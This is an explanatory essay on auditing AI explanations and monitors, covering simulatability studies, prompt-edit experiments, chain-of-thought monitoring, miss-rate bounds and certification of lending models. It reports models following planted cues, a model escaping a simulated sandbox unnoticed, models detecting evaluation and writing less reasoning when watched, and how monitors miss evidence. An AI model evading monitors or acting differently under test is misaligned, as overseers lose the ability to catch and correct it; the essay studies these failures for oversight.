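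In this example, each model answered each version only once, and a model that gives the options similar probabilities may choose differently when asked again. To show that gender determined the choice, the auditor would have to run both versions many times and compare how often the model swerves.

### Finding causes by editing the prompt

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a pipeline that collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most from real conversations with chatbots. A language model reads the responses and flags behaviour that seems odd. It then proposes possible causes and tests them in 5 to 15 experiments. Each experiment edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate model judges how well the experiments support the conclusion. One investigation costs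 a dollar or two.

One prompt contained an animation script for Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain. The script included a function called randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from zero up to one less than its first input and adds the second input, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses (87%), Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made the equivalent mistake. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake occurred once in 30 responses, and with the names "upper" and "lower" it occurred 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference, and adding a comment that stated what the two inputs do only lowered the rate from 87% to 73%. Gemma evidently relied on what the names suggest, although its step-by-step account of the arithmetic was correct.

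Experiments like these produce many edits with known effects, which Karvonen and colleagues used to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in sentences, and the third lists the active features. The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated the chance that the edit would change the model's behaviour. Its score was the probability of ranking an edit that worked above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Opus scored 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the observer, the tool that writes descriptions lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.654.

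The tool's descriptions usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but they gave the causal link between them for only three of the 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour. In one failure, Gemma had to fill in the name of a channel on a streaming site and copied "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated function, the only place it appeared in the prompt. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is the name of one, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter.

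These tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a secret habit into a model and an auditor had to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted habit stands out in the activations because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. The cause of an ordinary mistake is in the prompt, among many other possible causes.

A model's written reasoning can also point to the wrong cause. A small Qwen model was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when CHIVE moved it to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses.

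### People read explanations differently

Almost all these observers were language models, chosen because they are cheap. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also recruited 28 people. They took 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered, wrote or generated seven variants of each, and asked the participants to predict GPT-4's answers to the variants. Accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

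This is a problem for oversight because readers who feel much surer but are hardly more accurate may stop checking. The participants' notes show that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also decided the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail drew people away from a correct guess. For example, one participant reasoned that since the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

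Automated observers seemed to benefit far more than people did. Averaged over explanations from three models, a weaker observer gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15. The comparison is loose because the human participants saw only a sample of GPT-4's explanations. But on the questions they answered, the automated observer matched their predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses. A gain measured with a language model is therefore weak evidence that a loan applicant or a regulator would understand the system better.

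The form of the explanation matters a great deal too, at least to automated observers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three small language models answer questions about short passages, and asked an observer to predict each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions:

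| What the observer received | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The words with the highest attribution scores | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| High-scoring evidence, rephrased by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| A justification the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution score, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's chain of thought, written before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

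Single words were nearly useless, and the evidence lost most of its value when it was rephrased more fluently. Chains of thought did best, partly because they contain facts about the passage. For example, one included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and the observer correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Such facts help predict any competent reader's answers. Llama 3's chain of thought raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, so most of the benefit, as with the borrowed explanations, had little to do with the particular model.

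### Observers who don't need the explanation

A language model acting as observer may ignore the explanation and solve the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, looked for this in a version of the test where the observer studies some explained examples and then predicts a classifier's output for new texts. They chose the new texts so that the classifier labelled half of them correctly, which means an observer that always gave the correct answer would match it 50% of the time. On several datasets, observers scored above 70% knowing only the task and the category names, without having seen any of the classifier's decisions. To score that high, even an observer that is right whenever the classifier is right must reproduce more than 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

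Adding explanations seldom changed these predictions. In one test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, even the content of the explanations hardly mattered. One method presented words like "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the category "dentist", and another presented "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it, but the average score was 71.2% for both.

One remedy is to hide the category names, so that the observer has to predict "Class 0" instead of "surgeon". Poché and colleagues then tried an explanation that only associated Class 0 with the word "surgeon". It beat every genuine method because it revealed the hidden name, even though it contained no information about how the classifier works.

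The objection weakens the gains that Mayne and colleagues report less, since they subtract what observers achieve without explanations. An observer that ignores the explanation adds nothing to the difference, so for this reason their figures are more likely to be too low than too high. The objection matters when a gain is close to zero, because the explanation may have been useless or the observer may not have used it. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more heavily on the classifier's mistakes, which an observer can't predict just by being good at the task. They also recommend including an explanation that leaks only the category name, as a warning sign.

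A different kind of leak can occur when the observer reads an explanation of the same case it has to predict, because the explanation could reveal the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses such a test, with an observer trained on explained examples. It avoids explanations in sentences for this reason and uses only lists of input features, on the grounds that these contain no additional information. But the choice of features can also encode the decision. Such encoding is much less useful when the test explains one case and asks the observer to predict another, because it would reveal a decision the observer already knows.

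### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can reward a model for writing explanations that help an observer predict its answers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with two kinds of changed input. In the first, the prompt contains a planted cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the observer has to predict what the model would answer without it. Observers were scored on both detecting cues and avoiding false alarms, and training the model raised this score by about 35 points. On one dataset of logic problems, observers detected 12% of the cues that changed an answer before training and 87% after it, with false alarms below 3%.

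The trained model still follows the cues. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and adds that it probably wasn't. In its reasoning, the model writes that the act was inconsiderate and would likely count as unacceptable, then that it will adjust its response to the user's view. It answers that the act wasn't wrong. Because the reasoning now shows the cue's influence, an overseer can take it into account.

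The second kind of changed input consisted of varied questions on related subjects, and training improved predictions on these by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning. Hase and Potts found no transfer between the two kinds of training. Training on cues in favour of an answer raised the score for such cues from 34% to 72%, but raised the score for cues against an answer only from 53% to 57%. Training had taught the model to report one type of influence, and an auditor shouldn't assume that it would report others.

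Karvonen and colleagues trained models on CHIVE's experiments, which are more varied. In one version, the model had to predict whether a given edit would change its own behaviour. The ability carried over to new investigations, to prompts from a different source and to planted cues. On the new investigations, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did by reading the same conversations. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained a Llama model on the same data about a Qwen model, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. A Qwen model trained on the data about Llama likewise matched Llama. The training had evidently taught facts about a model that another model could learn just as well.

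That seems to conflict with the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations. But one experiment compares explanations from models as they are, while the other compares predictions after training. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that self-knowledge might appear only with more training data. There is some evidence for self-knowledge so far, but not much.

Training models to explain their behaviour in open-ended sentences gave mixed results. Before training, their explanations of CHIVE's odd behaviours didn't help observers at all, unlike the explanations of heart disease and income in the study by Mayne and colleagues. After training, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones. The models confidently named specific edits that would change the behaviour, and were often wrong. Strong observers did worse because they gave up good predictions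 of their own, which weak observers had few of.

Training also changes the model being explained. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that nobody can prepare a lasting answer key, because whether an explanation is faithful depends on what the model currently decides. Explanations learned from last month's decisions could be out of date. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models learned from explanations of an earlier version's behaviour, while a second part of the training kept their behaviour close to an earlier version. Surprisingly and encouragingly, their explanations described their current behaviour better than the older behaviour they had learned from.

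A model can also change its behaviour to match its description of itself. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make the two agree, so that, for example, what a model says about how it handles requests involving discrimination matches what it does when it receives one. Pres and colleagues note that this can be done by correcting the description or by changing the behaviour. A lender could do the same with Anna's letter, either by giving the true reason or by starting to refuse everyone who earns less than $25,000. Both would raise simulatability, but only the first would tell Anna why the lender refused her.

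### Which changes to try

Suppose the auditor makes 100 copies of Anna's application that differ only in income. Readers of her letter will predict the results well because it mentions a threshold. If the copies differ only in how long she has held her job, readers will expect the network to refuse them all, but it will approve the ones that resemble Daniel's. The letter would score nearly perfectly on the first set and badly on the second, so a lender allowed to pick the test set can control the score.

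Changing one feature at a time also misses combinations, such as a low income that matters only when the job is new. Changing features freely produces impossible people. Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method to their breast cancer records and got a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. Taking changed cases from real records avoids this, but those cases have to be close to the original. In a test with one model, explanations improved predictions less as the cases moved further apart. For distant cases, the observer needs to know things the explanation didn't cover. For example, a model's explanation may be that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the observer would have to know what weight it would give for the bill.

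The people in Hong and Roth's first study gained 6 points when the changed question added background facts and lost 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the changed question. CHIVE's test counts an edit as effective if it moves the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, counts it as ineffective if it moves the rate by at most 15, and discards edits in between. This gives clear labels, but the test would exclude a serious effect such as an applicant's age shifting a lender's decisions by 30 points.

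Results also vary by subject. The normalized gain averaged 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas, where one Gemma model scored −30%, so readers would have done better without its explanations. Two models with overall gains of about 35% had gains of only 9% and 3% on questions designed to reveal social bias. A lender that reported only the overall gain would tell an auditor worried about discrimination very little. The auditor should choose changes that test for that concern, such as pairs of applications that differ in age or postcode, and should choose them before seeing any results.

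### Good averages and single letters

Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman in an executive job who had never married earned more than $50,000 in 1994. It explained that her occupation was the main factor and discussed her sex and education at length, but didn't mention her race or marital status. It then predicted that an otherwise identical woman who was Black and divorced did not earn more than $50,000. Because race and marital status changed together, the comparison doesn't show which one affected the prediction, but readers of the first explanation had no reason to expect that either would.

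Across all the models, income predictions were no more likely to come with a highly misleading explanation when race, sex or age had changed than when none of these had. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the misleading explanations mostly reflect difficulty in describing task-relevant factors, not an effort to hide social bias. That may well be true of the models in general, but it doesn't help the woman in the example.

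An average gain also doesn't show how many correct predictions the explanations turn wrong. If one lender's letters correct 150 predictions in 1,000 and turn 55 wrong, the net gain is 95, close to the figure for GPT-5.2. If another lender's letters corrected 95 and turned none wrong, the gain would be the same, but the letters would be much safer to rely on. An auditor who sees only the gain can't tell which lender this is, let alone whether Anna's letter is among the 55. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee.

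A model's stated confidence helps a little in judging which letters to rely on. Explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 raised observers' accuracy by 17 points when the model reported high confidence in its answer and by 9 points when it reported medium confidence. An auditor can still check Anna's letter most reliably by running changed copies of her application, several times each if the system's answers vary. But once the auditor has run a copy, nobody needs the letter to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues, discussing their own test, note that explanations would be most valuable where no such experiment is possible, for example in finding out whether a model behaved well because it recognized a test but didn't say so. In those cases, any confidence in an explanation has to come from the record of such explanations on questions that someone could check.

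## What do a monitor's case-by-case verdicts establish?

Suppose the lender replaces its network with a language model that reads each application, writes out its reasoning and then approves or refuses. To guard against age discrimination, the lender also runs a monitor, a second language model that checks each decision for signs that the applicant's age affected it. The monitor writes a new justification every time, so its explanations are as hard to combine as the lender's letters. Its verdicts are easier to check, because an auditor can resubmit applications with only the age changed, note which decisions change, and count how many of those the monitor flagged.

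### What the monitor reads and returns

Monitors differ in what they receive. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types. A prompt-only monitor reads just the request, an output monitor reads the request and the answer, and a chain-of-thought monitor reads the request and the reasoning. In practice a monitor may read all of these. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that typically one frontier AI agent reviews another agent's actions and the reasoning text in which that agent plans them.

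In Anwar and colleagues' formal description, a monitor assigns a probability to every possible verdict on a case, and the most probable verdict is its prediction. For one refusal, the lender's monitor might return an 85% probability that age mattered. A language model can add a justification, for example that the reasoning describes the applicant as "close to retirement" although the income and debts are within the limits.

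Providers also combine monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response: probes that read a model's activations, a model that reviews its work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. How many bad cases the layers catch depends on how they are connected. Suppose two layers each catch 90% of bad cases and their errors are unrelated. If the second receives only what the first has flagged, together they catch about 81%. If either can flag a case on its own, they catch 99%. If both layers miss the same cases, they catch 90% under either arrangement.

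A model jury decides each case by a vote among several language models. If three jurors are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time if their errors are independent, and 80% of the time if they are all wrong on the same cases. Models with similar training may well share their errors, so an auditor should test the whole jury instead of calculating its accuracy from the jurors' separate scores.

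### Adding up verdicts

An auditor can pool verdicts because each labelled case has a right answer that the verdict either matches or doesn't. Justifications have no such common measure, nor even the numerical scale that lets auditors average attributions. If the monitor flags one refusal over a remark about retirement and another because the reasoning mentions a graduation year, the auditor can count two correct verdicts, but the two justifications together don't describe a policy. Checking every justification and counting the accurate ones would produce a second error rate, but it would take much more work because a correct verdict can come with a wrong reason.

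Suppose the auditor has 300 refusals in which age is known to have mattered, and the monitor flags them all. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be

(1 − p)^300

If a monitor misses 1% of cases of a given kind, the probability that it catches all 300 in a test of independent cases is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. A monitor with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to catch them all. If the monitor does catch all 300, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate for such cases is below about 1%. With no misses, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. A single miss in 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

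The bound applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If the model's reasoning mentions age openly in 270 of the 300 refusals, but in the other 30 refers only to something correlated with age, such as a graduation year, then a clean record on those 30 gives a bound of about 10%, since 0.9^30 is about 0.042. If most age-related refusals in real use are of this harder kind, the monitor could be missing nearly one in ten of them. The auditor would need about 300 hard cases to lower that bound to 1%, and adding easy ones wouldn't help.

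The auditor also has to measure the false alarm rate on harmless cases, because the miss rate doesn't cover it. If age improperly affected 100 out of a million decisions, a monitor that missed 1% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct, even though both error rates are low. Reviewers would depend heavily on the justifications to decide which cases to pursue, and neither error rate measures how good those justifications are.

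### Which clue gave the case away

The location of the evidence can make a case hard for a monitor. When an agent deletes a log file without permission, the action itself is evidence of misbehavior. A deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, so the only evidence may be in the agent's reasoning. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

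A monitor's overall accuracy can hide failures in cases where the reasoning is the only clue. If a monitor catches all 270 cases in which the action is revealing but only 21 of 30 in which the reasoning is the only clue, it has caught 97% overall but 70% of the second group. The auditor can sort the cases by running the monitor again without the reasoning, since any case it still catches didn't require the reasoning.

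Anwar and colleagues define this kind of comparison mathematically. Let X be the request, Z the reasoning and Y the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether age affected a decision. The uplift δ is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the request and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads only the request. They prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √( 2 × I(Y; Z | X) )

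where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the reasoning adds about the property once the request is known. If that is 0.005, measured in natural-logarithm units, the uplift can be at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points, however capable the monitor is.

Reasoning can be essential to the answer and still not help with monitoring. In a programming task, the reasoning might determine which sorting method the code uses without indicating whether the code cheats on its tests. Anwar and colleagues prove that reasoning must be informative about the output to improve monitoring at all, but that this isn't sufficient.

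A real monitor can also fall short of the best possible one, and they trace this to two errors. The information gap is the monitor's failure to work out from the reasoning what the model will do. The elicitation error is its failure to judge the output correctly even when it knows the output. They expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two for current language models, which have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. If so, showing the monitor more reasoning would help less than using a more capable monitor or giving it more time.

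### When the bound no longer applies

The calculation with 300 cases assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. If the lender starts lending to small businesses, the monitor will read reasoning unlike any in the test. If the lender updates the language model, even familiar applications may produce different reasoning. Anwar and colleagues stress that uplift depends on the model that writes the reasoning as well as on the task. OpenAI reports in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that its standard tests found less incriminating information in that model's reasoning than in earlier models'. A miss rate measured on the earlier models therefore wouldn't carry over to Astra.

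Ordinary training can cause such changes. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies rewards that don't match what the developer wants as one cause. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues trained three small models to reason more briefly. They measured the normalized gain in simulatability from the models' reasoning and how well a monitor could detect outside influences on the models' answers. The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 versions. Detection mostly didn't get worse, except where the training had compressed the reasoning very heavily.

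Before training, one model decided diabetes cases mainly by blood glucose, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. It said yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After one version of the training, it said yes for about half of the patients with prediabetic glucose, and its answers to the same question varied much more. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. But admitting that a user's opinion influenced an answer takes only a sentence, and the trained models still did so at nearly the same rate as before. A provider that retrains its model therefore has to repeat each test, because retraining may change one result without changing another.

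### Four claims that need separate evidence

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that people often use evidence for one property of written reasoning to support a claim about another. They distinguish four:

| Property | Question | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer see any reasoning? | Access to the text |
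| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation behind the answer? | Measurements and interventions inside the model |
| Behavioural monitorability | Can a monitor detect the behaviour in question? | Accuracy on new cases, compared with a baseline |
| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers isolate a compact mechanism that produces the behaviour? | Interventions that change the behaviour predictably |

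The third property, monitorability, depends on the monitor. The same reasoning may be monitorable for an expert but not for a small language model. Li and colleagues ran two studies to show that one property can hold without another.

### A jury with the reference answer

In the first study, three language models searched pieces of code for security flaws. Each had to report whether a flaw existed, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged the analyses. The jurors saw the code, the model's reasoning, its final answer and the reference answer. They voted on each of the three points, and a fixed rule turned the votes into one of three labels: correct, partially correct or incorrect.

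The table shows the results for the model DeepSeek-14B on 59 tasks that Li and colleagues had kept apart from those they used to prepare the jury:

| Human label | Jury: incorrect | Jury: partially correct | Jury: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Correct | 8 | 9 | 14 |

The jury matched the human label in 25 of the 59 cases (4 + 7 + 14), an accuracy of 0.42. The human reviewer had labelled 31 of the analyses "correct", so always answering "correct" would have scored 0.53. The jury also scored below this baseline for the other two models. Across all three, it identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses. When Li and colleagues required it to quote evidence from the code, it made the opposite error and labelled almost no analyses "correct".

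The jury gave its top label to one incorrect analysis. The model had claimed that a null character in the middle of a text would make a program reserve too little memory, so copying the text would overflow that memory. But the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the first null character, so the program reserves enough memory. The analysis was coherent, and all the jurors accepted it.

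These figures don't estimate how often the jury would be right in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues deliberately overrepresented cases on which monitors err. The jury did better when it only had to separate correct analyses from all others, scoring 0.66 against a baseline of 0.53, though with 59 cases the difference could be due to chance. The tasks were not impossible to judge, since a second expert who saw the same material as the jury agreed moderately with the first reviewer, with a kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The jury's kappa with either human was about 0.15.

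Unfaithful reasoning doesn't explain the result, because a jury can judge an analysis against a reference answer whether or not the analysis is faithful. Li and colleagues also tested whether the stated reasoning affected the answer, by suppressing a direction in DeepSeek-14B's activations associated with identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of the 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This is limited evidence that the stated step played a part in the answer, partly because they could compare verdicts before and after in only 36 cases. The jury had the information it needed but judged badly, which in Anwar and colleagues' terms is an elicitation error, and making the model's reasoning longer wouldn't correct it.

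The jurors were already behind the best models when the study appeared, and Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to make better monitors. Once a monitor may be better than the people who label the test cases, the auditor can no longer judge its verdicts by whether they match those labels. The auditor then needs another way to label the cases, such as running the reported attack to see whether it works.

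### A monitor that didn't need the reasoning

In the second study, Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B 398 multiple-choice questions, with and without a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. With the remark, the model chose that answer 112 times. In 48 of these cases it had answered correctly without the remark, so the remark had probably changed its answer.

A monitor, GPT-5.4, then had to tell changed answers from unchanged ones, and it classified all 22 test cases correctly. But every changed case ended in the suggested wrong answer, and every unchanged case ended in the right one. Because the monitor had the answer key, it could have scored 22 out of 22 by checking only the final answers, so the test gives no evidence that reading the reasoning helped.

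The perfect score is also imprecise. Li and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 84.6% to 100% for the accuracy. Only the 11 changed cases among the 22 could have produced a miss, so by the same calculation as for the 300 refusals, the miss rate could be as high as about 24%.

Li and colleagues next looked for the place inside the model where the remark took effect. They copied activations from a run without the remark into a run with it and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer recovered. If m is the model's preference for the right answer over the suggested one, then

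restoration = (m after copying − m with the remark) / (m without the remark − m with the remark)

If the preference is 4 without the remark, −2 with it and 1 after copying, half of the lost preference has returned. If a place carried the professor's influence, copying there should restore more of the preference in changed cases than in unchanged ones. One of seven tests, a search over many places, found such a difference, but the difference disappeared when Li and colleagues tested the most promising places on other cases. The mechanism may be spread through the network, or their methods may be unable to find it.

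The reasoning mentioned the professor in 73% of the cases examined. The model therefore often acknowledged the professor's remark, but the acknowledgement may not describe how the remark affected the answer. A monitor can detect a behaviour perfectly in a test even if nobody knows how the behaviour arises or whether the written reasoning is faithful.

### Stating which conclusions the evidence allows

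Li and colleagues propose that any claim about overseeing a model through its reasoning come with a "licensing statement", which shows whether the evidence justifies the claim. The statement names the property claimed, the text or data examined, and the links of evidence between the model and the monitor's verdict. It marks each link as supported by a test, unsupported after a test, or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if all the links it requires are supported, conditionally licensed if some are assumed and none is unsupported, and not licensed if any is unsupported.

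In one example, a university uses DeepSeek-14B as a tutor and worries that it defers to false claims of authority. The second study's results support the link from the reasoning and answer to the monitor, so the university may use the monitor to flag influenced answers in similar cases. Nobody has tested whether the final answer depends on the written reasoning, so the university has only a conditional licence to assume that it does. The tests didn't establish that the reasoning reflects the internal computation. The university therefore has no licence to show students the reasoning as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

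The standard makes gaps visible but doesn't set how much evidence a link requires. In the example, 22 cases are enough for a link to be rated "supported", although an auditor concerned about misses might reject a bound of 24%. It would help if auditors also reported the number of cases of each kind and the result of a monitor without access to the reasoning.

The statement also has to specify how directly the evidence comes from the model. Li and colleagues distinguish internal activations, raw reasoning, processed reasoning such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown to the user. A summary can drop hesitations and corrections that a monitor would need, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was, so an error rate that a provider measured on raw reasoning doesn't apply to a monitor that reads summaries. Outside auditors often get nothing more detailed than a summary.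 *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys what providers offer, finds that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning but not the raw text, and that Anthropic's default setting for several models omits the reasoning altogether.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator. When several indicators show trouble at once, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. The last condition, that the monitor catches the harm, can fail simply because the monitor is weak. If developers published these indicators for every new model, auditors would know which earlier results no longer apply.

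### How informative written reasoning still is

OpenAI built the most widely used set of tests for monitorability. Guan, Wang and colleagues introduced its three types of test in *Monitoring Monitorability*. An intervention test adds something to the model's input, such as a hint, and checks whether a monitor can detect its influence. A process test checks whether the reasoning reveals a step needed for the solution. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) gives the example of asking the monitor which theorems a model applied. An outcome-property test asks the monitor to predict something about the result, such as whether the model will claim to have finished a task despite missing information.

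Guan and colleagues score the monitor with g-mean², which in its basic form is the share of bad cases caught multiplied by the share of harmless cases passed. A monitor that catches 80% and passes 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores zero, even if its accuracy is 95% because 95% of the cases are harmless.

Intervention tests need a correction because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. If it gives that answer 20% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it, the hint accounts for only about two-thirds of the hinted answers. A perfect monitor would not flag the remaining third, so it would seem to miss them. The measure adjusts for this, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) adds a filter for cases where chance variation dominates.

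OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than reading its actions and outputs alone. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI also found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning contained when asked to, so they are probably bad at disguising it too.

The evidence from the end of the year is less encouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control that reasoning. Models can do more without it as they get better at predicting text during their initial training, and with some design changes. Their control over it can increase with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful answers, and with training on text written by other models. The paper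 acknowledges that neither ability measures monitorability directly, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. The link between text prediction and ability without written reasoning is a particular problem because better text prediction is a basic goal of training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link and calls on all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

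*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports the AI Security Institute's tests of models before release. It finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

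In another test, the institute told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The 45% measures how well the monitor performs once the model tries, while the 16% also reflects the model's willingness to try. The monitor's performance also varied with the kind of case, since it caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

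The institute's tests also give reason to doubt test records in general. In 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the auditor's labelled cases aren't a fair sample of its behaviour in use, and a larger test wouldn't fix this. Besides simulating attacks, OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and audits its current internal traffic. This makes the cases more realistic but doesn't produce 300 known examples of each kind of failure.

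Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Anwar and colleagues reward a model for reasoning that helps predict its output. They compare the output's probability given the reasoning that led to it with its average probability given other reasoning the model wrote for the same request. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is based on log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. If the output is equally likely whatever the reasoning, the reward is zero. The method needs no labels or monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy a monitor. Bakker and Anwar report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) that it made reasoning more monitorable in all three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It is not yet known whether the method works for the largest models, which can do the most without written reasoning.

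凤凰网 reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. Age discrimination in lending is not hard to conceal and doesn't require long reasoning. A loan officer can decide an application in minutes, and a current language model could probably do it without writing anything down. The model's written reasoning might then contain no sign of age for the monitor to find, and a clean set of verdicts would reassure the lender without good reason.

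## What can be certified without a written rule?

A regulator may want stronger assurance than a monitor's record of no violations, such as a guarantee that the lender's network never refuses anyone because of age. The network has no written rule, but researchers have devised several narrower certificates. These cover a property of every decision, the region where one explanation holds, the facts that determine one decision, or how the provider computed an explanation. They require different kinds of access, and some give little assurance if the provider is dishonest.

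### Whether a feature ever matters

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one feature. The auditor makes up cases, submits them one at a time and receives a decision and an explanation for each. The model is sensitive to the feature if two cases that differ only in that feature can get different decisions.

The simplest method is to test random pairs of inputs that differ only in age. If age changes the decision in one pair out of a thousand, testing about 3,000 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding an example. This works for any model and needs no explanations. But if all 3,000 pairs agree, the auditor can conclude only that age rarely matters, not that it never does.

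A counterfactual explanation, which gives the nearest case with the opposite decision, can do much better. Suppose a lender uses the linear score

score = 3 × income + 4 × years in the job + 0 × age

with every feature on a comparable scale, and approves at 50 or above. An applicant with an income of 3 and 4 years in the job scores 25. The nearest approved case has an income of 6 and 8 years in the job, and the age hasn't changed. The boundary of a linear model is flat, so the shortest way across it changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Age didn't change, so its weight is zero, and a single query has certified that age never matters for anyone.

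That conclusion depends on the auditor knowing in advance that the model is linear. A neural network's decision boundary can bend, so age could be irrelevant near one applicant and decisive near another.

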